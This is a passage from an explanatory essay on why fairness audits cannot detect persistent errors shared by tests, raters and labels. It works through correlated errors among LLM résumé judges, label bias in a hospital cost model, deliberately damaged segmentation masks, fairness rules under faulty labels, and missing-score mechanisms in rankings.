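More data do not help. With 100 people in each group, the estimated gap of 5 points has a margin of error of about 3 points. With a million in each group the margin shrinks to 0.03 points. The employer then knows the recorded gap almost perfectly and knows no more about its cause. Worlds one and two are also only two of infinitely many possibilities:

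| Average merit, group A | Average merit, group B | Persistent error, group B | Recorded averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 65 | 0 | 70 and 65 |
| 70 | 70 | −5 | 70 and 65 |
| 70 | 73 | −8 | 70 and 65 |
| 70 | 60 | +5 | 70 and 65 |

Any set of recorded scores could have come from a test with no persistent error, if merit has the distribution the scores imply. The Fields Institute's *Impact of Bias on Hiring and School Admissions*, a summary of a talk by Gupta, describes a model in which a candidate's observed score is the true score multiplied by an unknown factor for the candidate's group. A factor of 65/70 would lower group B's average score from 70 to 65 and its standard deviation from 10 to 9.3. A fair test would give the same scores if group B's merit really averaged 65 with a standard deviation of 9.3, so an analyst who noticed the narrower spread could not tell from the scores alone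 whether bias had caused it.

Two analysts can therefore look at the same scores and disagree without either making a mistake. An analyst who assumes that the groups have equal merit will attribute the whole gap to error, while one who assumes that the test is fair will attribute it all to merit. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) reports the same difficulty in applying fairness methods to Facebook's systems. Without a measure of the truth, they write, methods that correct biased labels must make assumptions about how the true outcomes are distributed in each group. Other methods assume a particular causal account of how the bias arose, which usually nobody can verify from data.

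The correct ranking of two applicants can depend on which world is real. Suppose an applicant from group A scores 72 and one from group B scores 69, each with a margin of error of 3 points. The intervals, 69 to 75 and 66 to 72, overlap, so the poset approach leaves the pair unranked. The employer then tests both applicants nine times, and their averages stay at 72 and 69. The intervals shrink to 71 to 73 and 68 to 70, so the applicant from group A now ranks higher. In world two this ranking is wrong, because the applicant from group B has a merit of 74. More precise measurement has led the method to rank the pair wrongly, when it had been right to leave them unranked. *Secretary Problems with Biased Evaluations Using Partial Ordinal Information*, a journal article on the poset method, assumes that each applicant has a hidden true score consistent with the partial order. The wrong ranking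 violates that assumption, and the employer could not detect this from the scores.

Real hiring records pose the same problem. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4 million job applications to 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics screened all of them with models that score how applicants play a set of online games. Among applicants who reported their race, the models recommended 58.3 percent of applications from White people and 52.5 percent of those from Black people. The gap could reflect a difference in suitability for the jobs, an error in the scores or both. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the games predict job performance, and without such a measure the recommendations are compatible with all three explanations.

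In the lecture slides *Bridging Algorithms, Law and Practice*, Gupta (2023) writes that it is "unclear" whether anyone can quantify bias, but that employers may at least know whether scores are too high or too low. For example, an employer who is sure that the test never favours group B can rule out the last row of the table, but not the other three. Ruling out more rows requires evidence from outside the scores.

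### When raters share an error

Asking several people to judge each applicant seems to offer such evidence. Salem and colleagues, whose intervals can come from interviewers' ratings, suggest that several scoring algorithms could supply the ratings instead. Whether this works depends on whether the raters err independently, because a rating also has three parts:

rating = merit + error shared by all raters + this rater's own error

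Averaging ratings reduces the raters' individual errors but not the error they share. Suppose five interviewers all undervalue a foreign degree by 5 points. An applicant whose merit is 70 might receive ratings of 63, 64, 65, 66 and 67, an interval that excludes her merit. If the interviewers then talk until all their ratings are between 64 and 66, the interval narrows but still excludes 70.

Wang (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Biases in Evaluation*, considers course evaluations in which students' ratings of an instructor depend on the grades they received. If the instructor grades generously, the whole class may rate the course too highly, and averaging the ratings does not remove this bias, even in a class of 200. Wang proposes an algorithm that corrects for the bias, but it needs the students' grades, which are not part of the ratings, and some assumptions about how grades influence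 ratings.

When judges share errors, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose that half of all applicants are qualified and that each of two judges is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and both call an applicant qualified, the chance that they are right is 94 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 80 percent, and adding more judges who make those mistakes would not raise it.

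This matters in practice because many organisations screen résumés with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind AI chatbots. A panel of models from different companies is an inexpensive way to get several opinions, but those opinions are independent only if the models err independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

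Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of these pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For two typical models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The true correlation may be lower, because a mistake in a human rating shifts both models' errors in the same direction and makes them look more alike.

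A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If ρ is 0, ten judges count as ten. If ρ is 0.5, ten judges count as 1.8, and no panel can count as more than 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators was taken as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 290 of those (90.9 percent). Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent of their unanimous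 verdicts. The models also tended to err in the same direction. When all nine were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only a sixth of all items.

More capable models do not solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right more than 90 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller, less accurate models had an average error correlation of about 0.2 and were equivalent to more than three independent judges. A panel mixing strong and weak models had even more independent errors,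 but its majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three strong models (91.5 against 93.3 percent). Greater independence does not always make a panel more accurate, since judges who guess at random are also independent.

Hard items, which people also get wrong, seem to explain only a small part of the errors that models share. Kohli simulated independent judges who found the same items hard, and shared difficulty explained only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main dataset. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty and found that the correlation between strong models hardly changed. Whatever the cause, when every judge makes the same mistake on a résumé, an employer cannot detect it by checking whether the judges agree.

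All three studies needed an answer key to find errors. If the key contains the same error as a model, the model's answer counts as correct and the error goes unrecorded. This is a serious limit for hiring, where no key exists. Castleman (2026) notes in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that outside researchers lack a large collection of résumés whose true ranking is known, and had to construct a dataset to test the models. Many of the models did not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate or reliably decline to choose when two candidates were equally qualified. An employer who relied on such a model to decide which pairs to leave unranked would get rankings that the evidence does not support.

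Researchers can find some shared errors by experiment. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applications that were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, recommended men 1.9 percentage points more often than women. Of the twelve later models tested on gender, ten recommended women more often, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear difference. In the race tests, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, while nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black names.

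A panel of the later models would therefore tend to agree on a small advantage for women. An employer could not tell from the panel's verdicts on real applicants whether the women were better or the models were biased toward them. Gao and colleagues could tell because they had made the applicants equal. Their results also show that it is risky to assume the direction of a bias. An employer who raised women's scores to offset the 2023 model's bias would have made the error worse for most of its successors.

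Applicants may also mistake shared errors for independent judgements. In the pymetrics data, 4 percent of the people who applied for ten positions got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Such an applicant might conclude that ten employers had separately found her unsuitable, when one vendor had scored her play in largely the same games each time. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large firms and found repeated rejections about as often as expected from independent decisions. When they ran every pymetrics applicant through every pymetrics model, each applicant got a positive recommendation from at least one, though some of the 4 percent may really have suited none of the ten jobs they applied for.

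### Checks from psychological testing

Psychologists have studied unfair tests for much longer than computer scientists, and their standard checks miss the same kind of error. One check looks for unfair questions by comparing how often people from two groups with the same total score answer a particular question correctly. If members of group B do worse on it than members of group A with the same total, the question may be biased against group B. Psychologists call this pattern differential item functioning.

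The method compares questions with one another, so it misses a bias that affects all of them equally. The Rasch model, a standard model of test answers, shows why. The chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose that awkward wording on every question affects each member of group B like a 0.5 drop in ability. On a question of difficulty 0, a member of group A with an ability of 0 has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, while an equally able member of group B has a 38 percent chance. But the analyst compares people with the same total score, and these two people's totals differ. The member of group B with the same expected total as the member of group A has an ability of 0.5, which the wording offsets, so that person's chance is also 50 percent. On a harder question, of difficulty 1, both have a 27 percent chance. Their chances match on every question,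 so no question looks unfair.

The check can even lead an analyst to remove a fair question. If only one question in a long test has no awkward wording, the member of group B with an ability of 0.5 has a 62 percent chance of answering it correctly, compared with 50 percent for the matched member of group A. The analyst would flag this question, the only fair one, as biased in favour of group B.

Another check compares test scores with later job performance, usually as supervisors rate it. If people with the same score go on to earn the same ratings in both groups, the analyst concludes that the test treats the groups alike. This can expose a biased test only if the ratings do not share its bias. Suppose that merit, test scores and ratings are all on the same scale, and that the firm has averaged out the random error. Members of group A who score 65 earn an average rating of 65. The ratings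 of group B members with the same score depend on two persistent errors:

| Error in group B's test scores | Error in group B's ratings | Average rating of group B members who score 65 | What the analyst concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65 | The test is fair |
| −5 | 0 | 70 | The test is biased against group B |
| −5 | −5 | 65 | The test is fair |
| 0 | −5 | 60 | The test is biased in favour of group B |

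In the third row, supervisors undervalue group B by as much as the test does, so the analyst approves a biased test. The result is worse in the last row, where the test is fair but the supervisors are not. The analyst may then "correct" the test by taking 5 points away from everyone in group B.

Fairness checks on machine-learning models have the same weakness. Bakalar and colleagues point out that popular measures, including calibration, treat the labels as true. They add that papers often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. A model trained on the ratings in the third row could be perfectly calibrated within both groups and still undervalue everyone in group B by 5 points. Biased records in medicine or criminal justice can mislead in the same way.

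### The Aspiring Minds case

The Aspiring Minds data, which Salem and Gupta used to demonstrate the poset approach, show how much an evaluation depends on what the analyst accepts as the truth. The data come from *AMEO 2015* by Aggarwal, Srikant and Nisar (2016), which contains job seekers' personal details, employment outcomes and scores on AMCAT, a test sold by the Indian assessment company Aspiring Minds. Salem and Gupta found the 16.95-point gap between otherwise similar women and men in a regression on the computer-science scores.

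A linear regression that includes gender normally reproduces each group's average score in the data used to fit it, so the 16.95 points summarise a pattern in those data and do not alone prove that the model is wrong. Salem and colleagues write that the model has learned a trend that can harm some women, and that it need not underestimate every woman.

The recorded data fit several possible explanations of the trend. Women with a given record might really have known less computer science, perhaps because the record omits something relevant, such as programming experience. The test might have understated what they knew. Or the other recorded attributes might mean different things for women and men. For example, if colleges graded women more generously, equal grades would not indicate equal skill.

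Part of the problem was detectable. In the sample used to train the model, women averaged 455.30 points and men 478.05, a gap of 22.75. Salem and colleagues note that this gap was slightly larger than in the full dataset, and suggest the difference as one possible reason for the trend. Anyone with the full dataset can find this kind of error by comparing the sample with the rest of the data.

An error in the test itself is another matter. Salem and Gupta's correction treats the test scores as true, so it exposes only errors that the predictions do not share with the test:

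prediction − test score = (merit + error in the prediction) − (merit + error in the test)

Suppose that a test understates women's merit by 10 points, and that a model's predictions for women are on average 25 points below their merit. The analyst sees predictions that are on average 15 points below the test scores and raises them by 15. The corrected predictions now match the test scores on average, but women's intervals are still centred an average of 10 points too low. If the original predictions had been only 10 points below merit on average, the analyst would have seen no bias.

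Measures of the model's accuracy would not have helped, since they also use the test scores as the standard. According to Gupta's slides, the model explained about 57 percent of the variation in scores among men and 63 percent among women. These figures suggest that it predicted women's scores slightly better than men's, but they do not show what the test measured.

The test scores can also be compared with the employment outcomes in the dataset, but those outcomes reflect employers' decisions, which may share the test's errors, especially if employers relied on the test when hiring. Aspiring Minds' *National Employability Report* (2014) uses the scores to look for bias in those decisions, examining which factors influence employment outcomes apart from merit, "signaled by AMCAT score". If employers preferred men to women with equal scores, this analysis could reveal it. But if the test understated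 women's merit, an employer that treated men and women with equal scores the same way would look unbiased while rejecting women who were better than the men it hired.

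## What happens when the recorded outcome is itself wrong?

A model trained on faulty labels, such as those from the supervisors who undervalued group B, reproduces their errors and still passes any test that uses the same labels. Score intervals fitted to those labels are shifted by the same amount as the labels.

Label bias is systematic error in the labels that differs between groups. It is probably the most common error that a model's own tests cannot detect, because few organisations record what they actually care about. Courts want to know who will commit a crime but have records of who was arrested, and hospitals want to know who needs care but have records of who received it. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, think this mismatch exists in virtually every setting where organisations now use such models. *Statistical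 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that a model trained on biased historical records can carry their bias forward under "a false claim of fairness".

### A health-care model that predicted costs

US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing help and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. They had access to its inputs, scores and the label it predicted, which outside researchers rarely have. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme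 and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The model used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. Black and White patients with similar risk scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

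The researchers then compared the scores with a second set of records, on patients' health. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The scores could match costs only by understating Black patients' illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and the demands of work, and to Black patients' experience of the health system, including lower trust and doctors' biases.

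Comparing predicted costs with actual costs could not have revealed this error, however many patients the data covered. The researchers found it because the hospital also held diagnoses and laboratory results. But the health records show only that the two labels give different results. To conclude that cost is the wrong label, the researchers had to judge what the programme was for. They accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice, since the programme is partly meant to save money. The count of chronic conditions is also imperfect because it omits undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap in illness may be larger than the recorded one.

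To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome each model predicted. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored as highest risk.

| Label | Black share of the top 3 percent | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
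|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The other columns differ much less, so anyone comparing the models only on overall performance would have had little reason to worry about the choice of label.

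The larger change reported in the study's abstract, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from swapping patients, not from changing the label. Among the patients the original tool had automatically identified, the researchers replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below the cutoff until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This measures how far the tool was from treating equally ill people alike. A model trained on a better label might not close the whole gap.

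Human review did little to correct the error. Doctors made the enrolment decisions for most patients, and 19.2 percent of the people enrolled were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9 percent.

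The company that made the tool repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

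An employer would find this remedy harder to copy. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring models predict employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, which can reflect racial and gender bias. No laboratory test measures how good an analyst is. The firm could compare ratings with a measure such as the accuracy of each analyst's forecasts, but this would help only if supervisors don't also decide who gets the easy assignments.

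### When extra information makes predictions worse

Giving a model more information about each person usually improves its predictions of the recorded outcome, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that it can worsen predictions of the true outcome. Their rule is to leave out a piece of information if, among people who are alike on all other inputs, it is associated with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true outcome, or the reverse.

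Suppose the analyst firm has two offices whose staff are equally good, with merit averaging 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Each year's rating adds random error, also with a standard deviation of 10. Supervisors at head office are lenient and add 6 points to everyone's rating. Two analysts, one from each office, both received a 70 last year. Because half of the variation in ratings within an office is random, the best estimate for each analyst lies halfway between the rating and the office average:

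| Office | Average rating | Last rating | Expected merit | Expected next rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head office | 66 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| Branch | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 |

A model that uses the analysts' office will predict a rating of 68 for the head-office analyst and 65 for the branch analyst, and so rank the head-office analyst first, although the branch analyst is probably better. A model that uses only last year's rating gives both the same score. The first model predicts the firm's ratings more accurately, so an employer who sets interval widths by that accuracy would also give it narrower intervals.

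Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same pattern in a synthetic copy of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team released. They trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 variables, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

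If the label differs from the truth only by random error unrelated to anything in the data, extra information does no harm on average. To tell whether this is the case, an analyst needs to know how each input relates to the true outcome, which the records usually don't show. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, or checking how the choice of inputs changes under a range of plausible assumptions.

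### Correcting labels with assumed error rates

If an employer knows how often labels are wrong, it can correct for the errors. Suppose a label records whether an employee performs well. Let f be the share of poor performers whom supervisors record as good, and m the share of good performers whom they record as poor. Then

recorded probability of "good" = (1 − m) × true probability + f × (1 − true probability)

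and therefore

true probability = (recorded probability − f) / (1 − f − m)

Suppose a model gives an applicant a 55 percent chance of a good rating. If supervisors give good ratings to 20 percent of poor performers and miss 10 percent of good performers, the applicant's true chance of performing well is 50 percent. If they miss 40 percent of good performers in the applicant's group, and the 20 percent rate stays the same, the true chance is 87.5 percent. The same ratings are compatible with both answers, so the accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the assumed error rates.

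Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, show that these rates can also depend on the decision the model informs. They returned to the hospital data and treated high cost as a yes-or-no sign of high need. Among patients outside the programme, 37 percent of those without high need had high costs anyway, and 39 percent of those with high need did not. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64 and 13 percent. Closer medical supervision may explain the difference, since it leads to more treatment and spending. The difference barely changes the 2019 findings, because only 1.3 percent of the hospital's observations came from enrolled patients. It would matter much more at a firm that puts half of its recruits on a fast track, where managers watch them more closely and notice more of their successes.

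Guerdan and colleagues propose a method that corrects for label errors separately under each decision and accounts for past decisions not being random. The method requires that error rates be the same for everyone who received the same decision, and that the recorded data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. When the error rates are unknown, an analyst can estimate them from "anchor" assumptions, which specify how the label relates to the true outcome for certain people. For example, the firm might assume that its strongest applicants are certain to perform well. Label bias that differs between groups violates the first requirement unless the analyst estimates error rates separately for each group.

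### An experiment with deliberately wrong labels

In most real cases, nobody knows the true labels, so nobody can tell how misleading a test was. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, avoided this problem by starting with labels they trusted and adding errors to some. In image segmentation, a model marks which pixels of a picture belong to an object, and its labels are hand-drawn masks of the object. The researchers took 30,000 photographs of faces, left the men's masks unchanged and shrank a chosen share of the women's. They trained a model on this altered dataset and scored it separately against the altered masks and the originals.

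The score was the overlap between the model's mask and the reference mask, divided by the total area the two cover. The gap was the men's average score minus the women's, in percentage points.

| Share of women's masks damaged | Gap measured with damaged masks | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| 100% | about 2.6 | 21.0 |

Between the first two rows, the measured gap shrinks slightly while the true gap triples, so an analyst with only the damaged masks would conclude that the model had become a little fairer. The model is least fair when every woman's mask is wrong, yet the damaged masks make it look almost fair.

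As a simplified example, suppose the object covers 100 pixels and a damaged mask covers only the inner 80. If fewer than half of the masks are damaged, the model scores best by correctly marking all 100 pixels, but it loses points whenever the test uses a damaged mask. If most of the masks are damaged, the model scores best by marking only 80 pixels, which matches most of the test masks but always misses 20 pixels of the object. If all of the masks are damaged, the model makes the same error and gets a perfect score. The measured gap is therefore largest when about half of the masks are damaged, and it shrinks as the damaged share rises from there to all of them.

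Three of the same researchers had earlier called this the "biased ruler" effect. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), they found it in medical labels that nobody had damaged on purpose. Software had helped draw these labels, and comparing them with higher-quality ones showed a systematic bias. Training a model on the biased labels amplified the bias.

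Evaluating a model against biased masks can also make a successful correction look like a failure. Parikh and colleagues built a model that learns each group's style of mask and then draws every mask in the style of a trusted group, in this case men. When half of the women's masks were damaged, this cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5. But the measured gap rose from 11.5 to 12.0, because correct masks differ from the damaged ones used to score them. When all of the women's masks were damaged, the method reduced the true gap only from 21.0 to 8.9.

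### Looking for suspect labels without clean ones

Parikh and colleagues also tested a way to find suspect labels using only the damaged data. It adapts a technique called confident learning, which looks for labels that contradict a model's high-confidence predictions.

The analyst splits the images into five parts and predicts the masks in each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model is used to check labels it was trained on. The analyst then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the model's average confidence in that class across the pixels labelled as that class. In one run the thresholds were 90 percent for the object and 96 percent for the background. If a mask labels a pixel as background but the model gives the object a 93 percent probability, above the object's threshold, the analyst flags the pixel. Last, the analyst compares how many flagged pixels each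 group has, relative to the size of the object, and whether each group's masks seem too large or too small.

When no masks were damaged, the audit estimated an error rate of about 3 percent for both men and women. The women's rate rose to 9.3 percent when the researchers damaged a quarter of the women's masks and to 15.0 percent when they damaged half, while the men's rate stayed near 3 percent. The audit also correctly indicated that the women's masks were too small. But when all the women's masks were damaged, the overall rate of suspected errors fell to 3.1 percent, close to the 2.1 percent found in undamaged data.

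The audit works only if the model can learn the right answer from the labels that remain correct. If some supervisors at the analyst firm undervalued foreign employees and others did not, similar employees would have conflicting ratings, and a similar audit might detect the conflict. It would find nothing if all the supervisors shared the bias. Parikh and colleagues came close to this case in a smaller test with four simulated annotators. One was accurate, and the other three shrank masks by different amounts, which altered 85 percent of the women's masks and 65 percent of the men's. The true gap was 8.9 points, but the measured gap was 0.7, and the audit found nearly the same error rate in both groups.

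The audit also assumes that the model's confident disagreements come from bad labels rather than harder images. In a set of skin-lesion photographs with no added damage, it flagged 27.2 percent for darker skin and 13.9 percent for lighter skin. Careless masks could explain the gap, but so could lesions that are harder to see against darker skin. The researchers therefore treat the results as signs of possible bias rather than measurements of it.

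A few trustworthy labels helped much more. In another of the smaller tests, further training on 200 images with clean masks reduced the true gap from 10.7 points to 0.5.

### Which fairness rules survive wrong labels

Many employers impose a fairness rule on the model instead of trying to repair their labels. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) worked out what happens when an organisation applies such a rule to faulty data. In their model, people are either qualified or unqualified, and the organisation accepts everyone whose score reaches their group's cutoff. It chooses the cutoffs using the faulty data, and the researchers then check whether the fairness rule holds for accurate data.

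Without a fairness rule, the group that the labels undervalue loses out. Suppose the analyst firm hires anyone who appears to have at least a 50 percent chance of being qualified, but 40 percent of qualified foreign employees have been recorded as unqualified. A foreign applicant with a true chance of 70 percent appears to have a chance of 0.6 × 70, or 42 percent, and is rejected. Only foreign applicants with a true chance above 83 percent are hired. If the firm required an apparent chance of 65 percent, it would hire no foreign applicants, because even one certain to be qualified would appear to have a 60 percent chance. Liu, Dean and colleagues reached a related result in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), showing that an institution selects too few members of a group when it systematically underestimates their scores.

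Now suppose the firm adopts a fairness rule. It might require equal selection rates, equal acceptance of qualified people (the same share of them in each group), or equal acceptance of unqualified people. Take 1,000 foreign applicants, of whom 500 are qualified, and a cutoff that accepts 400 of the qualified and 100 of the unqualified. If 40 percent of the qualified are wrongly labelled, whatever their scores, the figures change as follows:

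| Foreign applicants | True labels | Faulty labels |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Acceptance of the qualified | 400 of 500 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Acceptance of the unqualified | 100 of 500 (20%) | 260 of 700 (37%) |

The selection rate doesn't depend on labels. The acceptance rate for qualified applicants stays at 80 percent because the 300 still labelled as qualified are a random sample of all 500. But those labelled as unqualified now include 200 qualified applicants, most of whom the firm accepts. A firm that equalised acceptance rates for applicants labelled as unqualified would think it was too lenient with foreign applicants and would raise their cutoff.

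Liao and Naghizadeh prove this pattern in general. When labels instead overrate unqualified members of the advantaged group, equal selection rates and equal acceptance of the unqualified still hold, but equal acceptance of the qualified generally does not. They also tested the theory on US credit scores, taking the recorded repayment rates as true and then lowering those of Black borrowers. Equal selection rates and equal acceptance of the qualified still held. A lender that maximised only profit excluded all Black borrowers, even at fairly low levels of bias.

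These results depend on the labelling errors being random among qualified people. If the 200 wrongly labelled foreign applicants included all 100 qualified ones the firm rejects, then in the faulty data the firm would appear to accept every qualified foreign applicant.

A fairness rule can also remain satisfied while the decisions get worse. When labels undervalue applicants, both groups face higher cutoffs than they would with accurate data, so the firm turns away good applicants from each group at equal rates. Still, in experiments with census and credit data, Liao and Naghizadeh found that models with a fairness rule were sometimes more accurate on the true labels than models without one, because the rule kept them from fitting the false labels too closely.

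Errors in the features, such as test scores, do more damage. If the data understate one group's scores, none of the three rules generally holds. But if the error affects only qualified people or only unqualified people, a rule that concerns only the other category still holds. In a simulation where only qualified members of the disadvantaged group had understated scores, equal acceptance of the unqualified still held and the other two rules failed.

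The result for equal selection rates may not carry over directly to hiring, because Liao and Naghizadeh assume that the error is gone by the time the firm applies its cutoffs. If the idioms are still in the test when new applicants take it, the firm can equalise selection rates by counting whom it selects, but it cannot tell whether equal rates are the right target, since that depends on how many people in each group are qualified.

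## How do missing scores and records distort a ranking?

Scores and labels can be missing as well as wrong. An applicant may have no test result, references or credit history. Whoever builds the ranking can fill the gap with a stand-in value, which statisticians call imputation, or leave the missing item out of the average. This choice can determine who ranks first. Whether it is a good choice depends on why the value is missing, and people usually can't tell that from the records alone.

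### Why a score might be missing

Suppose a college asks for an entrance-test score and some applications arrive without one. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms that could explain the missing scores, following definitions Donald Rubin published in 1976.

Scores are missing completely at random if the chance that a score is missing has nothing to do with the applicant. A computer fault that erased a random tenth of the scores would be an example. The remaining scores are still a representative sample, so the college's averages are less precise but not biased.

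Scores are missing at random if the chance that a score is missing depends only on data the college has recorded. Suppose test centres closed in rural areas, leaving 40 percent of rural applicants without a score, compared with 10 percent of urban applicants. Suppose also that within each area, chance alone determined who could take the test. The reported scores over-represent urban applicants, but the college knows where everyone lives, so it can use the scores of rural applicants who took the test to estimate the scores of those who couldn't.

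Scores are "missing not at random" if the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself, even among applicants with the same recorded data. This happens when applicants see their results and send only the good ones. The reported scores are then higher than the missing ones, and adjusting for home address or school grades doesn't remove the difference.

The college would like to know which mechanism produced its gaps. Take 600 applicants with top school grades, of whom 300 report a high score, 100 report a low score and 200 report nothing. These figures fit at least two explanations:

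| Explanation | Reported high | Reported low | Missing, truly high | Missing, truly low | Truly high overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing at random | 300 | 100 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Missing not at random | 300 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 50% |

In the upper row, a third of applicants did not report their scores, regardless of what they scored. In the lower row, every high scorer reported and two-thirds of the low scorers did not. The college sees only the reported scores and the number of missing scores, which are the same in both rows.

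Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that any not-at-random model can be converted into a missing-at-random model that fits the recorded data exactly as well. A model of incomplete data has one part that describes the recorded values and the pattern of gaps, and another that describes the missing values, given what was recorded. Data can contradict only the first part. An analyst can therefore keep the first part of any not-at-random model and replace the second with the assumption that missing values are distributed like the known values of people with the same record. In the example, that means splitting the 200 gaps in the same 3-to-1 ratio as the reported scores.

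Researchers sometimes publish tests of whether data are missing at random or not at random. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test is valid only if its not-at-random model is correct, which the recorded data cannot establish.

A survey of 2,074 Slovenians, taken a month before a vote on independence from Yugoslavia, illustrates the problem. Many people answered "don't know" when asked whether they would turn out and whether they favoured independence. Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74 to 89 percent for the share who would turn out and vote yes. Some of these models reproduced the recorded answers perfectly but gave widely different estimates of the missing ones. The missing-at-random versions of the best-fitting models all gave 89.2 percent, and the real result was 88.5 percent.

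Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using the missing-at-random assumption in the main analysis. The vote is good evidence for the assumption in that survey, because it showed the actual result, which the survey answers alone could not. It is much weaker evidence for the assumption among college applicants, who can gain by hiding a bad score.

### Ranking an applicant with a missing score

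The mechanism matters most when the college has to compare individuals. Suppose each applicant takes two tests, scored from 0 to 100, and merit is the average of the two. Applicants average 60 on each test. P scores 90 and 70, for an average of 80. Q scores 92 on the first test and 85 on the second, but the college never receives the 85. R also scores 92 on the first test, but gets 30 on the second and withholds it.

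The true averages are 88.5 for Q, 80 for P and 61 for R, so Q should rank first and R last. But Q and R have the same record, a 92 and a gap. Any method that works from the records must give them the same value:

| Treatment of the gap | Second score assumed | Average for Q and R | Compared with P's 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the pool average | 60 | 76 | Below |
| Predict from the first score | 76 | 84 | Above |
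| Ignore the gap | 92, in effect | 92 | Above |
| Allow any possible score | 0 to 100 | 46 to 96 | Cannot be ranked |

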